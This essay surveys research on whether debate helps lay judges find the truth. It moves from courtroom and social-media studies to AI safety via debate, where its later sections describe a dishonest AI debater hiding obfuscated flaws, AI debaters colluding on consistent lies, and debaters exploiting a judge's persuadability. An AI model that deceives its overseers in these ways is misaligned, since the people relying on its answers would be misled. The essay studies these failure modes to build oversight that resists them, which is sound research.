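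So the audience took little notice of how many people on stage agreed, which matters to anyone who hopes that visible agreement among debaters will persuade onlookers. But the participants were mostly highly educated, and the researchers measured attitudes and intentions rather than the accuracy of beliefs. The person defending science was also always right. If a reply works by making the first speaker look less credible, a confident false reply to a true claim might work just as well. To find out whether replies make audiences more accurate, researchers would also have to test false replies to true claims.

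Leticia Bode and Emily Vraga measured factual beliefs more directly in *See Something, Say Something* (2018). They showed people a simulated Facebook feed with a post that falsely blamed genetically modified mosquitoes for the spread of the Zika virus. Onlookers were less likely to believe the claim if they also saw a correction, whether it came from articles the platform displayed or from other users who linked to a reliable source.

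The source of a correction seems to matter, though. In an earlier experiment by Vraga and Bode (2017), a single correction from another user did not reduce false beliefs about Zika, but one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, did. It is sensible for a busy reader to rely on the source, but some of the benefit then comes from trust in the agency and not from the argument, and that trust would do harm whenever the agency was wrong. *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer* notes that little is known about how best to word such replies. Politeness may not matter much to the audience, judging by the title of another study, *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*. If so, the more respectful tone that Klein found on argument maps may do more for the people arguing than for the people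 reading.

### What people miss when they can't ask

Someone who listens to a conversation hears the same words as the people in it but often understands less. Schober and Clark (1989) showed this with a game in which one player described a set of abstract figures and a partner, who couldn't see the first player's figures, put a matching set in the same order. The two could talk freely, while other people listened and tried to arrange the figures too. The listeners made more mistakes than the partner, even if they had heard every word from the beginning, and those who started listening in a later round did even worse.

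The partner had an advantage because they could ask questions. If a description was unclear, the partner said so, and the speaker tried another until the partner understood. An onlooker who needed another hint could not ask for one. Players of such games also develop their own shorthand. In *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* (Rogers, Fay and Maybery, 2013), different people described the same shape as an ice skater, a ballerina and a piranha fish. Once a pair has settled on "the ice skater", they can stop describing the arms and legs, and a newcomer may not know which shape they mean.

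Speakers don't fully correct for this on their own. Rogers and colleagues asked 100 students to write descriptions of shapes for themselves or for one, four or nine other people. The students wrote more for others than for themselves, but no more for nine people than for one. In a second experiment, 250 students played the game by text chat in groups of two, three or five. Their opening descriptions were about as short as the notes students in the first experiment wrote for themselves, presumably because they expected questions. Players wrote more in the larger groups, but the extra words came from the back-and-forth rather than the opening descriptions.

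This may explain an earlier finding by Fay, Garrod and Carletta that outsiders understood the agreements reached in ten-person discussions better than those reached in five-person discussions. Larger groups contain more people who don't follow something, and the answers to their questions also help outsiders. Describing odd shapes is very different from arguing about energy policy, but the result suggests that telling two debaters that a hundred people will read the transcript isn't enough. Putting someone in the room who knows as little as the readers and is willing to interrupt would probably help more.

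Suppose the supporter of Diablo Canyon says "you still have the evening ramp", and the opponent replies "not with the batteries they're adding". Both know that solar power fades at sunset just as people come home and switch things on, so other sources have to make up the difference within a few hours. A reader who doesn't know this can't tell whether the reply answers the point. The debaters may also both know something that neither mentions, such as how much of the plant's output the state could replace by burning gas, which would raise emissions.

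Omitting these unspoken facts is a serious loss, because a point that a debater accepts against their own interest can be strong evidence. A transcript mostly records what the two debaters dispute, so the claims they agree on are most likely to be missing. A debate tool for outsiders could have both debaters list what they already agree on before they start. Someone who knows nothing about power plants would then mark every line that needs explaining.

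## Rival advocates before a lay decision-maker

Trials are an old example of debate held for a third party. The judge or jury usually knows less about the case than either lawyer. Economists and psychologists have studied whether such a listener can learn the truth from two people who each want to win.

### How self-interest can bring out the facts

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts made the classic case for rival advocates in "Relying on the Information of Interested Parties" (1986). Suppose a flood ruins a shop, the true loss is $60,000, and the owner and the insurer both have the receipts that prove it. Any wrong award would hurt one side, and that side can correct it by producing the receipts. The insurer will do so if the judge is about to award $80,000, and the owner will if the judge is about to award $40,000.

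The judge in this argument doesn't have to be clever. Facing the owner alone, a shrewd judge could assume the worst about any receipt the owner failed to show, but a trusting judge would be fooled. An opponent protects the trusting judge too, as long as several assumptions hold:

- **The judge can verify claims.** Each side may keep quiet but can't get away with a lie. If the owner could forge receipts, the judge would have two sets of papers and no way to choose between them.
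- **The side that needs a fact has it.** If only the owner knows that half the stock had already spoiled, the insurer can't reveal it.
- **Every mistake hurts somebody in the room.** If the owner and the insurer both gain by blaming the city's drains, neither will defend the city.
- **The judge can understand the proof.** Honest accounts are no help to someone who can't read them.

*Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court that has all the evidence and must choose between the interpretations offered by two opposing sides. If the court can always tell which interpretation the evidence supports better, both sides will offer the most likely one, because an exaggerated interpretation would lose to a more modest one. If the court sometimes picks the weaker interpretation by mistake, both sides will exaggerate, because a bold claim with some chance of success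 can be worth more than a safe one.

These exaggerations don't cancel out. Suppose the evidence points to $60,000, the insurer argues for $50,000 and the owner for $100,000. The insurer's figure fits the evidence better, so the court is twice as likely to accept it as the owner's, but the average award is still about $66,700, which is too high. In the model, the bias favours the side with the more extreme and less likely interpretation. It disappears as the evidence grows or the court gets better at comparing the two interpretations.

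### Choosing the rules when time is short

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, looked for the rules of debate that would produce the fewest wrong verdicts when a listener has time for only two arguments. In courtroom terms, there are five items of evidence, each favouring either the plaintiff or the defendant, and the side with at least three should win. The listener doesn't know which side any item favours. The debaters know all five, can't lie, and can cite only the items that favour them. The evidence can be divided between the two sides in 32 ways, all weighted equally, so a listener who tossed a coin would be wrong in 16 of them on average.

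If only the plaintiff speaks, and wins by citing any two favourable items, the plaintiff wins wrongly whenever exactly two items are favourable, which is true in 10 of the 32 cases. The listener can reduce the wrong wins to four by dividing the items into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, and requiring both cited items to come from the same group, since only four pairs qualify. A plaintiff who deserves to win always has a qualifying pair, because any three items must include two from the same group.

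Now suppose the plaintiff cites one item and the defendant answers with one. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that the best possible rule of this type makes three mistakes, and gave an example:

| Plaintiff cites | Defendant wins only by answering with |
|---|---|
| Item 1 | Item 2 |
| Item 2 | Item 3 or 5 |
| Item 3 | Item 4 |
| Item 4 | Item 2 or 5 |
| Item 5 | Item 1 or 4 |

A plaintiff who has only items 1 and 2 will cite item 1 and wrongly win, because the defendant doesn't have item 2. A plaintiff with only items 3 and 4 can do the same by citing item 3. A plaintiff with items 1, 3 and 5 will wrongly lose, because the defendant can answer any of them with item 2 or 4.

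All five items carry equal weight, but under the rule, item 3 does not count as an answer to item 1, or item 1 as an answer to item 3. This seemingly arbitrary restriction works because the listener can learn from what the defendant leaves out. A defendant who answers item 1 with item 3 must not have item 2, which would have won. The plaintiff therefore has items 1 and 2, needs just one of the remaining two, and has a 75% chance of deserving to win.

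People seem to have a similar intuition about replies. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine that an opponent had shown that education was getting worse in Bangkok. The students could reply with equally good evidence that it was improving in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. The groups were small, and the students were choosing what would persuade, so their answers don't show that listeners who think this way reach better verdicts.

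| Rule | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Plaintiff alone cites any two items | 10 |
| Plaintiff alone cites two neighbouring items | 5 |
| Plaintiff alone cites two items from the same group | 4 |
| Both sides cite one item at the same moment (best rule) | 5 on average |
| Plaintiff cites one item, then defendant answers (best rule) | 3 |
| Defendant must answer a Far Eastern city with another, and any other city with another of those | 7 |

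When each format uses its best rule, a two-sided debate leads to only one fewer mistake than a single speaker. With the simple rule about cities, the debate leads to three more mistakes than the single speaker would.

Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a debate that never leads to a wrong decision. The plaintiff names three items, and the defendant wins by proving that one of them favours the defence. A plaintiff who has three good items can't lose, and one who has fewer must name at least one that the defendant can disprove. The listener checks only one item, and AI debate relies on a similar incentive. But the method depends on the listener being able to recognise a proof.

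### Paid experts and problems with known answers

Researchers can rarely tell whether a real jury was right. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) avoided this difficulty in *Nothing But the Truth?* by using multiple-choice maths problems from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Their 324 subjects, all enrolled in undergraduate classes, had 60 seconds to choose between two answers. They earned 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank.

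A control group worked alone. For the other groups, the experimenters picked two people at random before each problem, showed them the correct answer and had each recommend an answer to the rest. One of these "experts" earned 50 cents for every subject who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every subject who got it wrong. The other expert's payments were the reverse. With the usual eleven subjects, each expert could gain or lose up to $5.50 on a problem. The subjects knew that one expert was paid for right answers and the other for wrong ones, but not which was which. Both experts were free to lie.

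In theory the subjects should have ignored both experts, because a subject who can't solve the problem has no way to choose between an expert who says "a" and one who says "b". In practice, the experts sometimes both gave the right answer, and subjects were then 37 percentage points more likely to be right than when the experts disagreed. The subjects seem to have assumed that opponents who agree must be telling the truth, which was a good assumption because both experts lied about the same problem only twice. Agreement between the debaters was useful to the observers here because the debaters had opposite interests.

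When the experts contradicted each other, their answers alone did not clearly help the subjects. Boudreau and McCubbins then tried fining experts for lying, or checking their statements and replacing any false ones with the truth. In another version, the experts exchanged up to three rounds of reasons, and the subjects read the transcript.

| Added rule | Rise in the chance of a right answer, compared with working alone | Rise in earnings per problem |
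|---|---|---|
| None, when the experts disagree | 14 points (not significant) | None |
| 50% chance of a check, no fine | 23 points | Almost none |
| Experts exchange reasons | 43 to 44 points | 13 to 15 cents |
| $1 fine for every lie | 51 points | 23 cents |
| $15 fine for every lie | 56 points | 29 cents |
| Certain check, no fine | 54 points | 24 cents |

The columns differ because a blank answer counted as wrong for accuracy but cost no money. A subject who guesses instead of leaving blanks will get more answers right without earning any more on average. This probably explains the result for the 50% check. The choice of measure also affects how competition alone is judged. It significantly raised accuracy across all problems, including those where the experts agreed, but its effect on earnings fell just short of significance. Boudreau and McCubbins concluded in 2008 that competition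 by itself improves decisions, but a year later they wrote that it "tended not to help subjects, in the aggregate".

A $1 fine made experts 41 percentage points more likely to tell the truth, close to the 44 points for a $15 fine, even though the hostile expert could often have made more than a dollar by lying. Checks without a fine had no clear effect on honesty.

Even when the experts exchanged reasons, the friendly one always told the truth and the hostile one always lied. The two never agreed, yet the subjects did much better than people who worked alone. A score based on agreement would have rated all of these debates failures. However, every session had two experts, so the experiment can't show whether the subjects needed the argument between them or would have done as well with one expert's reasons.

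### Who benefits, and on which problems

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, reanalysed the same experiments to see which subjects had benefited. They divided the subjects at the median SAT maths score and called the upper half "sophisticated". They also separated the problems that most of the control group got right from those that most got wrong. The table shows estimated earnings per problem in cents. Someone who guessed every time would average zero.

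| Condition | Lower scorers | Higher scorers | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Competing experts only | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| 50% chance of a check, no fine | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| $1 fine for every lie | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Experts exchange reasons, free | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Experts exchange reasons, $1 each time | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |

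Competition between experts did not by itself help the lower scorers, who earned about as little as they would have without the experts. Boudreau and McCubbins report that fines, checks and reasons all closed the earnings gap between lower and higher scorers. The evidence is convincing for fines, which cut the gap to 4 cents or less, but much less so for reasons. When the experts had to pay to give reasons, the gap was 11 cents, almost the same as the 12 cents with competition alone. Only the 12-cent gap was statistically significant, mainly because it was estimated more precisely. The lower scorers clearly benefited from hearing reasons, but it isn't clear that they caught up with the higher scorers.

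On hard problems, where subjects most needed help, those who read the experts' reasons earned 12 cents and those who got only the experts' answers earned 13. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the reasons were too difficult to follow, or that the experts accused each other of lying. The 50% check left subjects worse off on hard problems than working alone, perhaps because they trusted false statements that nobody had checked.

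Fines still worked on hard problems, but the experimenters could impose them only because they already knew the answers. In a dispute over Diablo Canyon, a referee could fine a debater for misquoting a report, but would have to wait years to know whether a forecast of next decade's electricity demand was wrong. A debate tool for such disputes has to rely more on reasons, which were least useful on hard questions.

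### When a second expert makes jurors doubt both

Expert testimony in real trials is often hard for jurors to evaluate. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to keep unreliable science out of court. The justices also expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to limit the harm if a judge admitted some. The psychologist Margaret Kovera has spent much of the past thirty years testing these expectations and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

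Levett and Kovera (2008) gave mock jurors a written trial transcript in which the defence called an expert. They varied the quality of that expert's research and whether the prosecution called an expert of its own. Some of the prosecution's experts specifically criticised the defence expert's methods. Calling an opposing expert led to more guilty verdicts whether the defence's research was sound or flawed, and whether or not the opposing expert discussed methods.

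An opposing expert can make jurors more sceptical without making them better at telling good research from bad. For example, if the opposing expert cuts the share of jurors who believe the defence expert from 70% to 50%, whether the research is sound or flawed, the jurors are no better at telling the two apart. Levett and Kovera's result resembles this case. A useful opposing expert would have reduced belief only when the research was flawed.

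Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, gives two reasons for the scepticism. When experts disagree, jurors suspect that each is a hired gun, and they take the disagreement as a sign that scientists in general have not reached a consensus. These suspicions can be reasonable, but neither helps a juror decide which expert is right.

An experiment with 155 mock jurors, who read about a sexual assault trial involving invalid testimony on hair comparison, gave a more encouraging result. A defence expert who explained its limits led to more not-guilty verdicts, while instructions from the judge made no difference. But the expert could also have had this effect by making jurors suspicious of all experts. Distinguishing the two explanations would have required a version of the trial with valid testimony.

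Kovera did find ways to help jurors recognise flaws. In one study, an opposing expert successfully used a visual demonstration to lead jurors through the flaws and show how they undermined the other expert's conclusions. In another, a well-informed cross-examination helped jurors notice that a study had no control group, though cross-examination did not help them notice that a psychological test was unreliable. This fits the maths experiments, in which people benefited most from reasons they could follow.

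Lawyers may also fail to find the flaw. Kovera and two colleagues showed attorneys good and bad versions of a study, and 95% said they would try to exclude it, regardless of its quality. They questioned the good version's methods as often as the bad ones'. Milgrom and Roberts's argument depends on the side that a mistake would hurt knowing how to correct it. Opposing experts identified the flaws when the researchers asked them to, but a lawyer must first think to hire one.

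Some Australian and Canadian courts have tried another arrangement, concurrent evidence, which lawyers call "hot tubbing". Before the trial, the two sides' experts work without their lawyers to write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. They then testify together about the disagreements and question each other. The joint report gives the jury the list of shared beliefs that an ordinary debate transcript leaves out. It might also reduce the impression that scientists agree on nothing. Kovera describes three studies of the method but gives no results.

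### Finding the truth and satisfying the parties

People want more from a court than accuracy. In "A Theory of Procedure" (1978), the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker argued that truth and justice are separate goals and may need different procedures. Their theory drew on earlier laboratory experiments, which Diamond and Zeisel called "a bold attempt" to find out which legal system better serves justice.

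Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, explains how Thibaut and Walker matched procedures to types of dispute. They called a dispute about what is true a cognitive conflict, and a dispute about who should get what a conflict of interest. For purely scientific questions they recommended an inquisitorial procedure, in which the decision-maker controls the evidence. For legal cases, which they considered conflicts of interest, they recommended an adversarial procedure, in which the parties control most of the evidence. The parties are then more likely to feel they had a fair hearing.

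In Milgrom and Roberts's model, rival advocates are valuable because they bring out the truth. Thibaut and Walker's view is nearly the opposite. They would probably have asked a neutral investigator whether California's emissions will rise after Diablo Canyon closes, and they might have left the advocates to argue over whether the state should close it.

They were writing after a decade of proposals for a "science court" that would settle disputed facts before politicians decided what to do about them. President Ford's administration set up a task force on the idea, which held a public hearing in 1976. Critics doubted that anybody could separate the scientific facts from the moral and political questions, and worried that cross-examination would make the facts harder to find. The proposal gained little further support.

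Sevier ran three experiments to see whether the public shares Thibaut and Walker's view. Participants associated inquisitorial procedures with factual accuracy and adversarial ones with fair treatment, but they didn't regard every legal case as a conflict of interest. They thought a murder trial with an unknown killer was mostly about truth, and a case about whether somebody had behaved reasonably was mostly about justice. They were also more willing to accept a tribunal and its decision when the procedure suited the dispute.

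These experiments measured what people believe about procedures, not how often each procedure reaches the right answer. Public acceptance matters to a court because it needs the losing side to obey. But people could accept an inquisitorial verdict because they think the procedure is accurate, even if the investigator missed the decisive fact and there was no opponent to point it out.

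## How AI debate is meant to lead a weaker judge to the truth

Thibaut and Walker would have trusted a neutral investigator with a purely factual question, but some questions are too hard for any human investigator, a problem AI developers increasingly face. A language model can draft a long legal contract faster than a lawyer can read it, and one misplaced comma might cost somebody millions. To train such models on human ratings, developers need raters to judge answers they could not have produced and don't have time to check.

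In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) compared AI debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion program's move is good. But if a second copy of the program replies and the two play to the end, the novice can count the score and see who won. They proposed doing the same with arguments.

### A contest for the judge's verdict

The basic game has five steps:

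1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

Developers would use the verdicts as training rewards over a very large number of games. If the method works, the systems learn that honest answers win. After training, a user could ask a question and stop at step 2, without running the debate.

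The game doesn't reward the debaters for agreeing. They may give the same answer, and neither has to defend an assigned side as a lawyer or tournament debater does, but they still compete for the verdict. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected the idea because the judge can't independently recognise honesty, so the two could collude on lies that fit together. Rewarding the debaters for agreeing would have the same flaw.

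Lying is harder for a debater that must state its answer first. In a small test by Irving and colleagues, an honest program and a lying one took turns revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit to the judge, an image classifier. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the lying program had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the lying program could change its answer.

### Narrowing a large claim to one point

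Researchers usually call the two AI systems Alice and Bob. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine that Alice has written a large change to a computer program and Bob is reviewing it. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function through that input and defends the result. Bob disputes one step of the trace, saying that a software library it calls doesn't behave as Alice claims. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one installed. The judge now only has to check which version is installed, and can ignore the rest of the program.

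The debate can be this short because it follows a single line of argument. Bob should choose his strongest objection, so if Alice can answer that one, she could probably have answered the others. The judge has to hold them strictly to that line. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of objecting, she would have lost, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. Friends planning a holiday should welcome a third suggestion, but in a debate the rule stops Alice from escaping a good objection by changing the subject.

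The judge's favourite in this debate changes from Bali to Alaska and back as new facts come out. A judge who stops listening as soon as they feel sure may therefore stop too early. Irving and colleagues want the debate to continue until one side doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as something to test in each setting. One reason to believe it is that a lie has to fit the surrounding facts. Suppose the debaters can see a photograph of a cat and the judge can't. Alice says the animal is a cat and points to its green eye. Bob says it is a dog and calls the green spot a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would continue above or below the spot. Bob now needs another lie, and eventually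 he has to lie about something that Alice can show the judge directly.

A commenter called rvnnt on the forum LessWrong expects the opposite on complex questions, because more capable debaters are better at arguing for false conclusions as well as true ones. On a question such as whether a piece of AI software is unsafe, a strong enough debater could convince a person of either answer about equally easily, so the verdict would depend mostly on something other than the truth.

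The comment responds to Tyre's *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* (2022), which expresses similar doubts. Tyre points out that a false claim can be short and attractive while its refutation fills a textbook, any part of which a dishonest opponent can attack. Tyre also compares debate to an efficient market in lollipops whose buyers expect three times the pleasure they will get from each one. Competition keeps the price down to the cost of production, but people still buy too many. Competing debaters would similarly find the most persuasive arguments and exploit any difference between what persuades the judge and what is true.

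The point about length is weaker against this protocol than against public argument, because the honest debater has to defend only the step under attack. A long argument is no easier to beat than a short one if every step is sound and the judge can follow each of them. The point about persuasion is harder to answer, since changing the order of speaking doesn't help a judge who gets the last step wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion after each statement and treating a debate as a failure if they are still changing sides at the end. That would identify a judge whom both debaters can persuade, but not one who settles on a falsehood.

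### What a simple judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple computer program to see how far debate might extend a judge's abilities. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

If a single adviser gives this judge a written proof, the judge can decide questions in NP, the class of questions for which every "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. With two debaters who both play perfectly, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. It includes, for example, whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

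Debate is more powerful than a single adviser because the debaters can reply to each other. A single adviser succeeds if some statement convinces the judge. In a two-step debate, Alice needs a statement that still convinces the judge whatever Bob says next. Each further round adds another reply that the debaters must take into account.

For example, suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes up to a million, when there are actually 78,498. She must then say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Her two figures have to add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

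A liar might avoid being caught by being vague. Alice could say that there are five primes between 0 and 10, with three "between 0 and 5" (2, 3 and 5) and two "between 5 and 10" (5 and 7), which counts 5 twice. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a remedy called cross-examination, which lets a debater question a separate copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later exchange. Alice's copy therefore has to say which half contains 5 before it knows which half Bob will attack.

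The comparison with NP slightly understates what a single adviser can do, since the adviser might do more than submit a proof. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a judge who can put random questions to one adviser can also decide everything in PSPACE. However, *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that such methods need an exact mathematical description of the calculation the judge is checking. If part of the calculation is human judgement, nobody can write that part down, and the judge can only ask a person and see what they say. Adding an opposing adviser lets the judge decide everything in PSPACE even in this case.

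In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out the minimum number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) of a debate that the judge has to read, which they call the debate query complexity. In their method, one debater writes out the result of every step in a calculation, and the other gives the location of one mistake. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to find the location and three more to check the step. They proved that a similar shortcut works for every question that debate can efficiently decide. They also proved that no method can do much better, since the judge must read at least 20 bits if the answer depends on all of a million input bits.

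This guarantee assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge follows a fixed program. A person checking one step of an argument about electricity demand would have to read much more than three bits to understand it.

The analogy also leaves out most of what makes people poor judges. Unlike the program, people get tired and tend to accept weak arguments for things they already believe. A person might also follow any three statements in a debate but lose track of all hundred. Irving and colleagues think that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve. The theorem doesn't establish whether people are above that threshold, and experiments with human and AI judges have given mixed results.

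### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters also have limited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and had no solution to it.

For example, suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes, and Alice falsely says that it is prime. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number has factors, but no known fast method finds them. Alice divides the range where the smaller factor must lie into ten intervals and says of each one that it contains no factor. One of these ten statements is false, but Bob has to guess which. Alice then divides the interval he picks into ten more. After six rounds, the chance that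 the interval Bob has picked contains the factor is one in a million. He will almost certainly end up challenging a true statement, and the judge will decide for Alice.

In this case Bob could show the judge the fast test. In many disputes he would have no such shortcut, and could only say there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge can't accept that, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Prime counting has the same weakness, since Bob can point to the wrong half only if he can count the primes himself.

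### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

One solution is to make Alice write out every step of her argument in a form that a person could check. Bob then points to one step, and the judge checks only that. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proposed this method in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and proved that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays constant however long the argument is.

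The main assumption is that such a written argument exists and that Alice can produce it. For the computer program, she would have to explain how and why every piece of code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this human-checkable argument can be far too long to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

A constant number of ratings can still be very large. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close to 75%. If an error of one percentage point in predicting human judgements shifts the final answer by at most one point, then by the published formula the judge would need roughly 20 million ratings for that single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues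 were trying to prove that the number doesn't grow as the argument gets longer, so a practical version could probably use far fewer.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced the prover-estimator protocol, which doesn't require the full argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

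Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Alice's reward is proportional to his error, so she gains very little from a flaw she can't find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average winnings over many questions with computing effort comparable to hers. But their formula for Bob's effort includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice has to split each claim into very few parts.

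An honest Alice can win if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the probability of the conclusion much. If she has only an unstable argument, she may lose even when she is right. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and a revision in July 2026 corrected the error.

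*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. If Bob shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to a few errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one of her subclaims at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose a claim is true only if most of 99 research papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are wrong. If Bob checks one at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding a wrong one. But if she says that 50 papers support the claim, one wrong statement is enough to reverse the result, and he may have to check all 50 to find it. The last column of the table covers the case where each subclaim rests on another argument of the same type, three levels deep.

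| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that would overturn it | Chance that one random pick finds an error | Chance of following the error down three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | About 1 in 4 | About 1 in 60 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 4 steps in a chain hold | 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 64 |
| All 100 steps in a chain hold | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

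If the rules allow only arguments that give Bob at least a one in four chance at each level, the first and third arguments pass. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, only how the argument fits together. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking questions can use substantially fewer checks.

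The drawback of these protocols is that some true arguments lose. It seems reasonable to distrust a conclusion about Diablo Canyon if one mistake among fifty uncertain judgements would reverse it. But a good mathematical proof is convincing even when it is long and every step has to hold. For such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the proof and leaving the less exact claims to debate.

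If an argument can survive a few errors, the judge may not need a second debater. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally able AI systems, at least one honest, which may be unrealistic. They designed a protocol in which the judge questions one system and checks a sample of the human judgements it relies on. Suppose the result can change only when more than 1% of those judgements are wrong. If that many are wrong, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding an error. But the system must fix its whole calculation in advance as a program, while Alice can decide how to split a claim as the debate proceeds.

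All of these protocols use human judgement to decide whether each step is correct. At best, they lead to the conclusion that people would reach if they had the time and patience to check everything. The 2023 protocol allows for raters who disagree at random, but its designers left open what happens when raters are consistently wrong about some questions. If nearly everyone overestimates how quickly California can build batteries, a debater who shares the mistake will win that step, and the final verdict on emissions may be wrong even though both debaters followed the rules.

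## Whether AI debate makes judges more accurate

Most experiments on AI debate use a much simpler format than these protocols. Two debaters argue for different answers in a few short speeches, and a judge reads all the speeches and picks an answer. Debate has made judges less accurate in some experiments and raised their accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points in others, depending largely on what the judge could find out without the debaters.

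### Early experiments and hidden text

The early experiments used human debaters and questions about long science-fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelance writers argued for each of two answers and chose up to three supporting quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds to skim the story and choose an answer. The quotations made the workers more accurate, but the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

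One possible reason was that the writers had not replied to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave the judges five minutes. Judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations alone, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

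Michael and colleagues hid the story from their judges, who saw only the speeches and the short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. With human debaters, most of them from a university debate team, the judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for consultancy. With GPT-4 as the debater, debate did no better than consultancy. Weak debating may explain this, since even the human debaters made serious mistakes. In 46% of the cases where the judge was wrong, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to reply.

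Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got good results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In their main test, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each speech and used the one that looked most persuasive. Software marked which quotations came from the story being debated.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
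| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

People got 18 of their 28 points from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. They could question the adviser and ask for quotations, and a genuine quotation can be useful even when a dishonest adviser picks it. When people misjudged a consultancy, it was usually because they had failed to get the key quotation from the adviser.

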